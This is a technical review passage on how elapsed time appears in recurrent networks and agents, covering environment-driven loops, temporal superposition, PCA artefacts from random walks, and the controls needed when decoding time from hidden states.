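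A ring in the hidden state can form without an internal oscillator. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained reinforcement-learning agents on mazes and simple video games. Each agent attempted the same maze or level repeatedly, and each new attempt returned it to the start without resetting its hidden state. After a few attempts, the agents settled into a consistent route, and their hidden states, projected onto the principal components, traced a closed loop. This happened in simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture.

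Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the repeating stream of observations. A single unit with a fading memory shows how this can work:

$$h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + o_t, \qquad |\lambda| < 1$$

If the observations $o_t$ repeat every 12 steps, $h$ also comes to repeat every 12 steps as the influence of the starting state dies away. If the route takes 20 steps, $h$ repeats every 20 steps. The unit does not oscillate on its own, so $h$ would settle to a constant if the observation stopped changing. The networks of DelMastro and colleagues, however, kept cycling under constant input. Holding the input constant is therefore a simple way to tell an internal oscillator from a loop that the environment drives.

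The position on an agent's loop indicates both how many steps have passed since the start of the attempt and where the agent is in the maze, and on a fixed route the two always vary together. Similar routes produced loops in nearby parts of activity space, and placing the agent in a state from a suitable loop let it find its route after about 50 steps instead of 250. The agents therefore used information about the route, but this does not show that they tracked time.

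The loops do depend on training in one respect. A loop can persist only if the actions it produces bring back the same observations. Li and colleagues searched from 100,000 random hidden states and found such self-consistent loops in trained networks but not in random ones. They also made small changes to the state and measured how fast the gap between the disturbed and original runs grew or shrank. On average it shrank in trained networks and grew in random ones. This second contrast is less informative because it depends on the scale of the random weights. With small enough weights, the gap would shrink in an untrained network too.

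### Storing inputs by their age

Some tasks require a network to know how long ago each input arrived, but not how long the trial has lasted. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, trained networks to repeat a stream of numbers after a delay of $k$ steps. With a linear update and a single input $x$, the hidden state is

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} W^s\mathbf{w}\,x_{t-s}$$

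where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the input weights. An input of age $s$ lies along the direction $W^s\mathbf{w}$, so its direction changes as it ages. With enough units, each age could have a direction at right angles to the others, as in the sequence above. If the network has to keep more ages than it has dimensions, the directions overlap, which Sharma and colleagues call temporal superposition.

Suppose a network of two units has to repeat each input after three steps. At every step, the recurrent weights turn the state by 90 degrees and shrink it to 70% of its length. The output reads the state along the direction for age 3 and sets negative values to zero (a ReLU function). An isolated input of size 1 then has the following effect:

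| Age of the input | Score along the output direction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The network outputs nothing before age 3 because the newer inputs all have scores of zero or less. It gives the right answer at age 3, followed by only a faint echo at age 7. But if another input of size 1 arrives two steps after the first, the scores add up to −1.04 when the output is due, and the network gives no answer. Sharma and colleagues found arrangements like this one when inputs were rare, with the directions from age 0 to age $k$ spanning about 270 degrees. When inputs were frequent, the directions spanned only about 90 degrees, which they suggest avoids the cancellation. The change between the two arrangements was abrupt. Networks with a nonlinear update could also erase an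 old input all at once, which would remove the echo.

After a single pulse, the state of this network spirals inwards and looks like a fading oscillator. With a stream of random inputs, the state moves irregularly, and once the first inputs have faded, its average no longer depends on how long the trial has run. The plot therefore depends heavily on which inputs the experimenter chooses. Even the age of a single input may be unrecoverable, because an input of size 1 at age 5 leaves the network in the same state as an input of size 0.24 at age 1. No decoder can separate age from size unless it already knows one of them.

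Storing several kinds of input increases the competition for space. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network storing $d$ kinds of input through a delay of $k$ steps must keep $d(k+1)$ combinations of kind and age, which is 20 for five kinds and a delay of three. When Sharma and colleagues gave two-unit networks five inputs of unequal importance, the networks kept all five with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only the most important one with longer delays. Holding an input for part of the delay would not have improved the output, so the networks either kept it throughout or dropped it.

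The best-performing 100-unit networks, which had to repeat 75 inputs after two steps, also grouped the stored inputs in directions that did not affect the output. However, the theory assumes that inputs arrive independently, and its sparse solutions depend on inputs being rare. Evenly spaced clicks violate the first assumption, so a network that receives them may arrange its memory quite differently.

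## Time-like components that smooth noise produces

A first component whose score moves steadily through a trial may come from a ramp, but PCA also produces such a component from noise that changes gradually from step to step. The two look so alike that a plot of the score and the component's share of the variance can't rule out noise.

### The components of a random walk

Suppose a network's hidden state moves by a random vector at every step, independently of all earlier steps:

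$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \boldsymbol{\xi}_t$$

This random walk has no mechanism for counting steps. But if the network has many more units than the trial has steps, the random vectors $\boldsymbol{\xi}_t$ are nearly orthogonal. If each has length 1, then by Pythagoras's theorem two states $s$ steps apart are separated by a distance of about $\sqrt{s}$. The states at the start and end of the trial are therefore the furthest apart, and PCA finds the direction in which the states are most spread out.

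With only three states, the states of the walk form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1. The first component runs parallel to the long side, from the first state to the last, and captures 75% of the variance. The scores on it rise in equal steps: −0.71, 0 and 0.71.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the components for long walks. Because $X_c = ULA^\top$, the scores are, up to scale, the eigenvectors of $X_cX_c^\top$, which holds the inner products between the centred states. Moore and Ahmed showed that the inverse of this matrix has a simple form (strictly a pseudo-inverse, since centring leaves one direction with no variance). It has 2 along the diagonal, except for a 1 in the first and last places, and −1 on either side of the diagonal. An eigenvector $\mathbf{u}$ with eigenvalue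 $\mu$ therefore satisfies

$$-u_{t-1} + 2u_t - u_{t+1} = \mu u_t, \qquad u_0 = u_1, \quad u_{n+1} = u_n$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. Cosines solve this equation:

$$u_t = \cos\left(\frac{\pi k(t - \frac{1}{2})}{n}\right), \qquad \mu_k = 2 - 2\cos\left(\frac{\pi k}{n}\right)$$

The half step hardly matters in a long walk, so the score on component $k$ follows $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. The variance along the component is proportional to $1/\mu_k$, which is close to $n^2/(\pi^2k^2)$ for the leading components. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the variance shares are

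$$s_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

| Component | Variance share | Cycles of the cosine per trial | Correlation with elapsed time (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 15% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7% | 1.5 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 4% | 2 | 0 |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein print the trace as $n(n+1)/2$, which is the trace for the uncentred walk. Dividing by it would give the first component a share of only 20%. They get the right shares by requiring the shares to add up to 1, while Moore and Ahmed use the trace of the centred matrix, $(n^2-1)/6$.

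The participation ratio of these shares is exactly 2.5, even though every step of the walk goes in a new direction. A researcher could therefore report a low-dimensional trajectory whose time axis correlates with elapsed time at 0.993, from a network that has no clock. The only hint in the first score is that it changes slowly at both ends of the trial and, in the middle, about 1.6 times as fast as its average speed.

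Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's simulations of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions very closely matched these formulas. Recurrent networks are much smaller, but Moore and Ahmed found that the first component's average share stays close to 61% even in walks with far fewer dimensions, although it varies more from one walk to the next.

If the network also has a real clock, the state might move by an additional 0.1 in one fixed direction at every step, a tenth of the length of the random movement. Over 100 steps, this raises the first component's share of the variance, the number that papers usually report, only from 61% to about 74%.

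A random walk carries some information about time, but not along any fixed axis. If the walk always starts from the same state, the squared distance from that state grows on average in proportion to the number of steps. With 128 equally noisy units, this squared distance varies randomly by only about 12% of its expected value, so a nonlinear decoder could estimate elapsed time fairly well. It would still be wrong to describe such a network by a ramp in its first score.

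### Why the plots show curves and loops

Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. For the first two components, $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, so the plot is a parabola. The first and third components give an S-shaped curve. The second and third give a curve that crosses itself once, forming a loop.

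These shapes are easy to misread. The parabola looks like a state that moves in one direction, then turns and heads somewhere else, so a cue near the middle of the trial would seem to explain it. In a 100-step walk, the full states at about steps 17 and 83 are about eight step lengths apart, but the curve crosses itself there, so the loop looks like a return to an earlier state.

The parabola turns at the middle of the recording, so refitting the components to part of the trial is a quick check on what causes a turn. If a curve turns at step 50 of 100, and refitting to the first 60 steps moves the turn to step 30, the turn probably comes from the length of the recording. A turn caused by a cue at step 50 would stay at step 50.

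### Other smooth signals

Successive changes in a recurrent network's state are usually correlated, which can make the artefact stronger. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a random walk with momentum, in which each step keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. The scores are still cosines. By their formula, the first component explains about 75% of the variance when $\gamma = 0.9$ and the walk has 100 steps.

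A pull towards a resting point weakens the artefact. They modelled this as

$$\mathbf{h}_t = (1 - \alpha)\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \boldsymbol{\xi}_t$$

where the state forgets its past over roughly $1/\alpha$ steps. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the plots for $\alpha = 0.0001$ were almost identical to those of a random walk. They began to differ visibly at 0.001 and were unrecognisable at 0.1. The artefact is therefore strongest when the network's memory lasts longer than the recording, and tasks that involve timing or counting tend to produce networks with long memories.

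*A critical initialization for biological neural networks* reports a similar pattern in 29 neural recordings, where components with more variance changed more slowly, as its theory predicted. A slow first component is therefore normal, and its slowness is not evidence of a clock.

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that PCA also produces wave-like components from signals that are smooth in time or space, and from brief signals that occur at shifted times. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on that paper, compares PCA of smooth signals to a low-pass filter. PCA picks out slow variation, which very different signals can share, so different datasets can yield similar components. The same happens with spatial data such as natural images, whose principal components also resemble sine waves.

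Kobak and colleagues worked through the case of shifted signals. Suppose every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, with its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t) = a_iz(t + \tau_i) \approx a_iz(t) + a_i\tau_iz'(t)$$

One component would describe the whole population if there were no shifts. The shifts add a second principal component, shaped like the derivative of the first, and keeping the next term of the expansion adds a third, shaped like the second derivative. If the standard deviation is 10 steps for the bell and 5 steps for the shifts, the second component has roughly an eighth of the variance of the first.

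Kobak and colleagues saw this pattern in the decision components of the vibration task. They think it was probably an artefact of pooling neurons from different sessions, because the animals' self-timed responses started at slightly different moments in each session. An experimenter can record all the units of an artificial network at once, which avoids this problem unless the analysis pools units from several networks. Units in a single network may still respond to a cue with different delays. The second component is then real, but it comes from one pulse passing through the network, so it is not an oscillation or a clock.

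### What averaging and held-out trials can show

Averaging trials doesn't remove the artefact. The average of independent random walks is another random walk with smaller steps, and variance shares don't depend on step size. Averaging 50 trials shrinks the movement by a factor of about seven but leaves the 61% share and the 0.993 correlation unchanged. By contrast, a ramp that repeats on every trial keeps its full size. Reporting how far the average state moves, in units of activity, as more trials are averaged is therefore useful.

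Fitting the components to single trials protects better against this problem, because each trial's random walk goes in its own direction. With 128 equally noisy units and enough trials, every component has close to 1/128 of the variance. If some directions are noisier than others, PCA ranks those first, but the average score on them has no consistent trend.

If the components come from averaged trials, projecting held-out trials onto them exposes the artefact. The score on a held-out trial is then a one-dimensional random walk. It may correlate strongly with time on that trial, but across trials it will fall about as often as it rises. The experimenter should therefore fix the component's sign on the training trials and average the signed correlation over the held-out ones. Averaging absolute or squared correlations would hide the artefact, because rising and falling scores would no longer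 cancel.

Moore and Ahmed's held-out test on simulated walks works for the same reason, since the direction the first half of a walk happened to take has no special importance in the second half.

Moore and Ahmed's argument about influenza relies on distances. Researchers had mapped the evolution of the H3N2 strain in an "antigenic space", where the distance between a virus and a set of antibodies reflects how poorly the antibodies recognise it. Two dimensions seemed to be enough, since adding more did not improve predictions. Moore and Ahmed found the same with artificial data from a 100-dimensional random walk. They also proved that a mapping method using only the order of the distances can place an infinite-dimensional random walk on a straight line with perfectly even spacing, which would look like an ideal clock.

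For a high-dimensional random walk, the mean squared distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them. The yearly averages of the influenza data followed this pattern, and Moore and Ahmed concluded that a walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced them. The same measurement is easy to make on a network's full hidden states. For a steady ramp, the squared distance grows with the square of the gap, meaning the number of steps between states. Smooth noise does this too over short gaps, so the measurement can distinguish it from a ramp only over gaps longer than the noise's correlation time.

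Testing on held-out trials cannot show whether a trajectory repeats for reasons other than timing. Suppose a network adds up its inputs, and the experimenter plays the same random input sequence on every trial. The state then follows the same random walk each time, so the time axis fits every held-out trial. A network that slowly settles after a start signal gives the same result.

| Measure | Independent random walks | One random walk, repeated on every trial | One ramp, repeated on every trial |
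|---|---|---|---|
| First component's share, average of trials | 61% | 61% | 100% |
| Correlation with time, average of trials | 0.993 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Movement left after averaging 50 trials | About 1/7 | All | All |
| Mean signed correlation, held-out trials | 0 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Mean squared distance between states | Proportional to gap | Proportional to gap | Proportional to gap squared |

Changing the input sequence would destroy the time axis in the middle case. Running an untrained network would help show whether training contributed to the axis.

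Held-out data also fail to distinguish signal from smooth noise if the experimenter transposes the table so that each column is a time step and each row is one unit on one trial. The components themselves are then cosines, which come from the smoothness that all the trials share, so new trials of pure noise will fit them just as well.

### Testing against surrogate data

*the purposeful drunkard*, a forum post about the artefact, calls a random walk the "null hypothesis" for ordered data. A recorded network may be smoother than a random walk, or may drift less, so a fairer comparison uses surrogates. These are artificial trials that are as smooth as the recorded ones but have no direction of movement in common. The test has five steps:

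1. Measure the autocorrelation of the hidden states on single trials, or the mean squared distance between states at each gap.
2. Generate surrogates with the same numbers of trials, steps and units. One simple way is to take the changes in the hidden state from step to step and cut them into blocks about as long as the changes stay correlated. Flip the sign of each block at random, for all units together, and add the changes up again.
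3. Check that the surrogates match the measurements from step 1. If the network's state tends to return to a resting point, block flipping will make the surrogates wander too far, and simulating a fitted model with a pull $\alpha$ should work better.
4. Run the whole analysis on the surrogates, including the alignment, averaging, centring and choice of sign. If the experimenter looked through five components for the one most like a clock, the same search has to be part of the surrogate analysis.
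5. Repeat this about 1,000 times. Compare the recording with the surrogates on the first component's share, on whether its score looks more like a cosine or a straight line, and on the signed correlation with time in held-out trials.

The held-out correlation is the most informative of these comparisons because a real ramp is also smooth, so surrogates matched to it may have similar variance shares and component shapes. For independent random walks, the mean signed correlation over 50 held-out trials will usually be within about 0.2 of zero, while a ramp that repeats on every trial will give a value near 1. A high correlation rules out noise that differs from trial to trial, but not a repeated input or a settling network.

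### When there are no repeated trials

When a trajectory happens only once, like the path of a network's weights during training, its resemblance to a random walk is hard to interpret. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a large image classifier, ResNet-50, to 71% accuracy, and in the middle of training its weights traced Lissajous-like curves very similar to those of a random walk. The network was learning, so such curves don't show that a trajectory is only noise.

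Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* by using a second measure. They trained 24 small transformers on sequences of 16 input-output pairs, each sequence following one linear rule. The number of rules in training ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one model had an unlimited supply. A model could do well by memorising the rules or by learning a general method (ridge regression) that also works for new ones.

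Carroll and colleagues applied PCA to the outputs of all the models at 2,203 points in training. With an intermediate number of rules, the trajectories bent towards the general method and then turned away to the memorised solution. This turn could have been a Lissajous curve on the plot of the first two components. They treated it as meaningful "only since it corroborates the trends" in the error on new rules, which they measured without PCA. That error fell while the models approached the general method and rose again after the turn.

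The timing supports their reading. The error on new rules was lowest after about 2,600 training steps for the model with 16 rules and after 14,700 for the model with 128. All the models shared the same checkpoints, so an artefact of the recording's length would tend to put the turns at similar times. The exact curves are less certain, because using only evenly spaced checkpoints gave fairly different curves.

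## Decoding elapsed time, and the controls it needs

A linear decoder can recover elapsed time on held-out trials even if the network has no clock. Any activity that changes in the same way after every cue will distinguish early steps from late ones, and most recurrent networks produce such activity.

### Fitting and testing a decoder

The simplest time decoder is a linear regression, which estimates elapsed time as a weighted sum of the units' activity:

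$$\hat{t} = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_t + b$$

The experimenter chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error on the training trials, then measures the error, in steps, on test trials at each elapsed time. A decoder can be accurate to a fraction of a step early in the trial and useless by the end, which a single overall score would hide.

The alternative is to cut the interval into bins and train a classifier to identify the bin, which works better when the path bends. A linear classifier can't separate the middle of a straight ramp from everything else, because a single threshold only cuts off one end, but it can compare two bins at a time. Cueva, Saez and colleagues (2020), in *Low-dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding*, trained one classifier for each pair of 100-millisecond bins, so fifteen bins need 105 classifiers. To estimate the time of a new state,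 they added up the confidence in favour of each bin across all its comparisons and chose the bin with the highest total. In a matrix of the pairwise accuracies, a block near 50% marks a period when the state doesn't detectably change.

As with variance shares, the test set should consist of whole trials, not randomly chosen time steps. A regression on 128 units has 129 adjustable parameters, so with only a few trials it can fit each trial's particular path. This matters much less with thousands of trials, but splitting by trial takes no extra work.

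The usual baseline is the same decoder fitted with shuffled time labels. *Low dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding* (2018), an earlier version of the paper by Cueva, Saez and colleagues, explains why the chance level for a classifier is U-shaped. If the guesses are spread evenly over an interval of length $L$ with midpoint $m$, the root-mean-square error at time $t$ is

$$\sqrt{(t-m)^2 + \frac{L^2}{12}}$$

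For a 100-step trial, this is 29 steps in the middle and 58 at either end, or 41 overall. Always answering "step 50", regardless of the network's activity, would give an overall error of only 29. A classifier with an error of 35 steps would therefore beat its shuffled baseline but do worse than a constant answer. A regression fitted to shuffled labels gives roughly that constant answer, so it sets a stricter baseline.

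Finally, the experimenter should test the decoder on intervals and conditions that weren't used to fit it. A decoder fitted to 50-step intervals and tested at step 50 of a 100-step interval will return 50 if the network tracks the number of steps, but 25 if the network follows the same path at half the speed. Zhou and colleagues found that the form of the code depends on the task, so success on the fitted interval doesn't predict which result will occur. Fitting the decoder after one stimulus and testing it after another shows whether the two conditions share a time axis.

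### Time in a state that is only settling

Suppose a cue sets a unit's activity to $A$, after which the activity relaxes towards zero:

$$x(t) = Ae^{-t/\tau} + \varepsilon$$

The time constant $\tau$ sets how slowly the unit relaxes, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The unit has no mechanism for counting steps, but without noise its activity $x$ gives the elapsed time exactly, as $t = \tau\ln(A/x)$.

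With noise, a small error in $x$ shifts the estimated time by that error divided by the slope of the curve. The slope has size $(A/\tau)e^{-t/\tau}$, so the standard deviation of the timing error is approximately

$$\sigma_t \approx \frac{\sigma}{|dx/dt|} = \frac{\sigma\tau}{A}e^{t/\tau}$$

For $A = 1$, $\tau = 20$ steps and $\sigma = 0.01$, this is $0.2e^{t/20}$. The table compares it with a slower relaxation and a ramp that rises by 0.01 per step, all with the same noise.

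| Elapsed steps | Error, $\tau = 20$ | Error, $\tau = 80$ | Error, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 60 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 2.8 | 1 |

For about the first 30 steps, the fast relaxation is a better timer than the ramp. By step 100, its signal has fallen to 0.0067, below the noise. About a quarter of the readings are then negative and have no logarithm, so the figure of 30 steps only indicates that the time information is gone.

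A linear decoder would also look successful, since a straight line fitted to this relaxation over 100 steps explains about 74% of the variance in elapsed time. That still leaves an error of 15 steps. Plotting the error against elapsed time is more informative, since an error that grows exponentially suggests relaxation. An error that grows slowly is harder to interpret. If noise enters an integrator at every step, it accumulates, and the timing error grows with the square root of time.

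Networks with many units can keep time this way for much longer. Averaging 100 units with the same time constant and independent noise cuts the error at step 100 from 30 steps to 3. Artificial networks often have no noise, so only numerical rounding limits the decoder. If a unit settles towards a value near 1 with a time constant of 20 steps, its successive states stay distinct in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for roughly 300 steps. Adding a known amount of noise to the recorded states before decoding gives a more meaningful measure of precision.

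A range of time constants helps too. Minimising $\tau e^{t/\tau}$ shows that the best time constant for reading time $t$ is $\tau = t$, which gives an error of about $2.7\sigma t/A$. With a suitable range, the error therefore grows only in proportion to the elapsed time. The brain may have a similar range. In *Neural population dynamics and temporal context cells in macaque medial parietal cortex*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons while monkeys watched eight-second videos, and found activity that drifted gradually with a spectrum of time constants. The monkeys then judged which of two frames had come first, and did better when activity during the judgement resembled activity during the video. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that slow drift may be useful to behaviour even though it isn't a dedicated clock.

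Changing the strength of the cue can reveal a relaxation. With $\tau = 20$, halving the cue puts the unit at each step where it would be about 14 steps later after a full-strength cue. A decoder fitted to full-strength cues would therefore overestimate elapsed time by about 14 steps throughout the new trials.

### Time codes in agents that don't need a clock

Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, compared a task that requires timing with one that doesn't. They trained 50 agents on each, with different random seeds:

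- In the duration-comparison task, an agent saw two stimuli separated by a 20-step delay and had to report which had lasted longer. The stimuli lasted between 10 and 40 steps, in multiples of five, and were never equal.
- In the memory task, an agent saw a stimulus on the left or right, waited 40 steps, and then had to choose the other side.

Each agent had an LSTM of 128 units followed by a layer of 128 linear units. One output from this layer set the probability of each action (the policy), and another estimated the value of the current situation, which is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Once an agent answered more than 90% of trials correctly, Lin and colleagues froze its weights and recorded its hidden states during 5,000 trials.

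Time was decodable in both tasks, and about equally well. It was also decodable during the delay in the duration task, when the agent had nothing to measure. Lin and colleagues then classified individual units by criteria from neuroscience. A "ramping cell" had a trial-averaged activity that correlated with time at 0.9 or more in size. A "time cell" had significant temporal information,

$$I = \sum_t p(t)\,\lambda(t)\log_2\frac{\lambda(t)}{\lambda}$$

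where $\lambda(t)$ is the unit's average activity at step $t$, $\lambda$ is its overall average and $p(t)$ is the fraction of the recording spent at step $t$. Both kinds also had to behave consistently across trials. The two tasks produced similar numbers of time cells, but the duration task produced more ramping cells.

In untrained networks, almost every unit qualified as a time cell, though none qualified as a ramping cell. Time cells were so common because of how Lin and colleagues set the chance level. They shifted each trial by a random number of steps before averaging, which leaves a nearly flat curve. Any unit whose activity changes in the same way after the start of every delay will exceed that chance level. The presence of time cells is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to time anything.

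The absence of ramping cells in the untrained network is weaker evidence that ramps come from training. Over a 40-step delay, a unit that relaxes with a time constant of 20 steps has a correlation of 0.97 with time, well above the threshold for a ramping cell, and time constants down to about ten steps would also meet it. But units in an LSTM with typical random weights settle too fast to look like ramps, because the forget gates are near 0.5 and the cell state roughly halves at every step. Starting biases that put the gates near 0.95 would give a time constant of about 20 steps, so an untrained network with a memory about as long as the trained one's would be a fairer control. Random weights may also be enough for timing itself, since an agent with its LSTM frozen at random weights has learned an interval-timing task.

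### Value estimates as a source of ramps

An agent can choose correctly in the memory task without tracking time, but learning to estimate value does involve time. The agents discounted future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so at the start of the delay, a reward 40 steps away is worth $0.99^{40}$, or 67% of its full value. An accurate value estimate therefore rises almost in a straight line from 67% to 100% as the reward approaches.

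To test whether value estimation caused the time codes, Lin and colleagues trained agents with separate LSTMs for value and policy. Many failed to learn the memory task. In those that succeeded, units in the value pathway included many time cells and ramping cells. They behaved almost identically after left and right stimuli, so they carried little information about what the agent had to remember. Units in the policy pathway oscillated during the delay, distinguished left from right, and included almost no ramping cells.

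This is good evidence that learning to predict reward produces ramps in these agents. It also makes the memory task a poor clock-free control for any agent with a value output. The same applies to a simpler version in which the left choice was always correct. The agent didn't need to remember the stimulus, and as expected, information about it faded from the hidden state during the delay, but time cells and ramping cells still appeared. A cleaner control would train the network only to produce the right answer, with no signal that depends on when the answer is due.

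In another version of the memory task, the agents moved around a triangular arena during the delay. Their LSTMs had 256 units, and many again qualified as time cells or ramping cells. But when the analysis also included location, shuffling the time labels didn't significantly reduce the information in the units' activity, while shuffling the locations did. So some of what looked like a time code in these agents probably reflected their location.

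### Correct trials, incorrect trials and lesions

Lin and colleagues fitted a decoder for elapsed time to correct trials of the duration task and found that it was just as accurate on incorrect ones. If choices depended on the time code, one might expect the code to be less accurate on incorrect trials. They concluded that the encoding of time was separate from the agents' decisions.

That conclusion seems too strong for these networks. The hidden state was reset to zero before each trial, the first stimulus looked the same every time, and Lin and colleagues describe no noise inside the network. The state at step 12 of the first stimulus must therefore be identical on every trial that gets that far, whatever the agent later answers. During the second stimulus, the state can differ only because the first one lasted longer or shorter. But the final action was sampled from the policy's probabilities,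 so the same hidden state could lead to either answer. Occasional wrong choices at this stage would produce the same pattern even if the network kept time perfectly.

Lin and colleagues pooled the states from all trials of a given condition and duration and trained the decoder on a random 60% of them. Without noise, many test states were probably copies of training states, so most of the decoder's remaining error would reflect how far the network's path departed from a straight, evenly paced line.

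The comparison is more informative in animals, whose activity varies from trial to trial. Rossi-Pool, Zizumbo and colleagues (2019) found in *Temporal signals underlying a cognitive process in the dorsal premotor cortex* that time-dependent signals in monkeys reflected the task sequence on both correct and incorrect trials. This fits the idea that some time signals follow a trial's structure without determining the choice, although errors could also arise at a later stage.

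Lin and colleagues also disabled units in two ways. In the lesion experiments, they set the hidden and cell states of chosen units to zero at every step, which also disturbed the rest of the network through the recurrent connections. In the silencing experiments, they ran the network normally, then passed a copy of its activity to the later layers with the chosen units set to zero, which left the recurrent activity intact. They disabled between 5 and 125 units at a time and repeated the random selection 50 times per agent.

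Lesions of time cells, ramping cells and randomly chosen units reduced performance by similar amounts in both tasks. Many more units had to be silenced than lesioned to produce a comparable drop, so the units mattered mainly through their effect on the rest of the recurrent network. The comparison between types of unit is less convincing, because the groups overlapped heavily. In the duration task, 5,889 of the 6,400 units across the 50 agents carried significant information about stimulus and time together, so a random selection would have consisted mostly of such units. Lesioning a unit also removes any other information it carries. If information about time is spread across the population, as Jarne and colleagues found in their networks, lesioning single units is an imprecise way to test whether behaviour depends on that information.

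### Precision in monkeys and trained networks

Cueva and colleagues asked how precisely time could be decoded from monkeys' neurons in four experiments. Two required the monkeys to track time. In one, monkeys reproduced the interval between two flashes, and in the other, they judged which of two stimuli had lasted longer. In the third, monkeys compared two vibrations separated by 3 or 6 seconds. In the fourth, a picture predicted whether a reward would arrive 1.5 seconds later, and the rule linking pictures to rewards changed between blocks of trials.

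The timing uncertainty, defined as the standard deviation of the decoder's error, was smallest in the two timing tasks. In the vibration task, the decoder could distinguish moments only if they were far enough apart, and in the reward task its accuracy fell to near chance about 500 milliseconds after the picture disappeared. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The interval-reproduction recording had only 48 neurons, with about 60 trials each on average, while the vibration recording with a 3-second delay had 160 neurons, with about 159 trials each.

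Differences in window length could have skewed the comparison between tasks, because guesses within a short window can't be far wrong. Random guessing gives an error of about 144 milliseconds at the middle of a half-second window and 1,155 milliseconds at the middle of a four-second one. Cueva and colleagues analysed the timing tasks over windows of roughly half a second, so they also decoded half-second windows of the other two tasks, and found timing uncertainty near chance in both. This makes the contrast with the timing tasks more credible, though the recordings still came from different animals and brain areas.

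Slow drift is also easy to mistake for a fixed point in a short window. The first 1.5 seconds of the vibration delay looked much like the whole delay in the reward task, and it became clear only in the later seconds that activity was still changing. The decoders could still recover the expected reward and the current rule in the reward task, so noisy recordings alone don't explain the poor time decoding.

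Cueva and colleagues then trained a separate network of 100 noisy units on each task. The network for the vibration task stored the first vibration using only fixed points, and time could not be decoded from its activity after the initial response. When they added an output that had to anticipate the second vibration, the network developed the same slow, imprecise time code as the monkeys. This is the most useful clock-free control in either study, because only the need to anticipate changed, while the task and the type of network stayed the same. The result supports their suggestion that the monkeys were preparing for the second vibration, although other mechanisms could produce similar activity.

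### Cumulative dimensionality

A time decoder can't tell a ramp from a high-dimensional sequence, since both give every step its own state. To separate them, Cueva and colleagues measured how many dimensions the trajectory had occupied by each moment of the delay, which they called its cumulative dimensionality. For the period from the start of the delay to time $t$, the method works as follows:

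1. Put three fifths of the trials in a training set and the rest in a test set, and average the activity within each.
2. Compute the principal components of the average training trajectory.
3. Reconstruct that trajectory from its mean and its first $k$ components, for $k$ = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
4. Take as the dimensionality the value of $k$ whose reconstruction comes closest to the average test trajectory.

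In an example with two neurons, the squared error was 14 with no components, 0.4 with one and 0.6 with two, so the dimensionality was one. The second component made the prediction worse because it captured noise from the training trials. On artificial data containing only independent noise, the participation ratio and the number of components needed to explain a given share of the variance both rose with time, while the cross-validated measure correctly stayed at zero.

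A "stabilised" random network served as a comparison for the monkeys and the trained networks. Such a network starts with random weights that produce chaotic activity, and training then makes it repeat one of its own trajectories reliably. Nothing in this training encourages a simple trajectory.

| Activity during the delay | Time decodable | Cumulative dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Settles at a fixed point | Only at first | Rises, then levels off |
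| Low-dimensional ramp | Throughout | Rises, then levels off |
| Stabilised random network | Throughout | Keeps rising |

In all four experiments, dimensionality rose for about 500 milliseconds and then levelled off or grew very slowly, even where time decoding was precise. The trained networks behaved similarly. When Cueva and colleagues subtracted each neuron's best-fitting straight line from its activity and decoded time again, timing uncertainty rose to near chance in the monkeys and the trained networks but stayed low in the random network.

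They concluded that ramps carried most of the information about time. But a slow relaxation would give much the same result, because a straight line captures 98% of its variance when its time constant equals the length of the window. Both tests are therefore stronger evidence against a rich sequence of states than for a steady ramp. The limit of Gao and colleagues also implies that slow activity of any kind tends to be low-dimensional. Cueva and colleagues accept that a sufficiently slow random network could look low-dimensional, but point out that such a network would also have to reproduce the fast changes in the first half second.

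A low-dimensional path makes a memory easier to read out at different times. A classifier trained at one moment to tell rewarded from unrewarded trials was almost as accurate at other moments, because the state moved mostly along directions that didn't affect the distinction. In the random network, the equivalent classifier's accuracy fell to near chance at other moments.

### How far the two studies agree

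Both studies decoded elapsed time from networks and animals whose tasks did not explicitly require it, so decoding alone can't show what a network is for. The studies seem to disagree about precision. Lin and colleagues decoded time about equally well whether or not the task required it, while Cueva and colleagues found a clear advantage for timing tasks. Noise probably explains much of this difference. In a noiseless network, even a tiny drift unrelated to the task can be decoded accurately, but in a noisy one the state has to move far enough at each step to be distinguished from the noise. Repeating Lin and colleagues' comparison with matched noise in both tasks would test this explanation.

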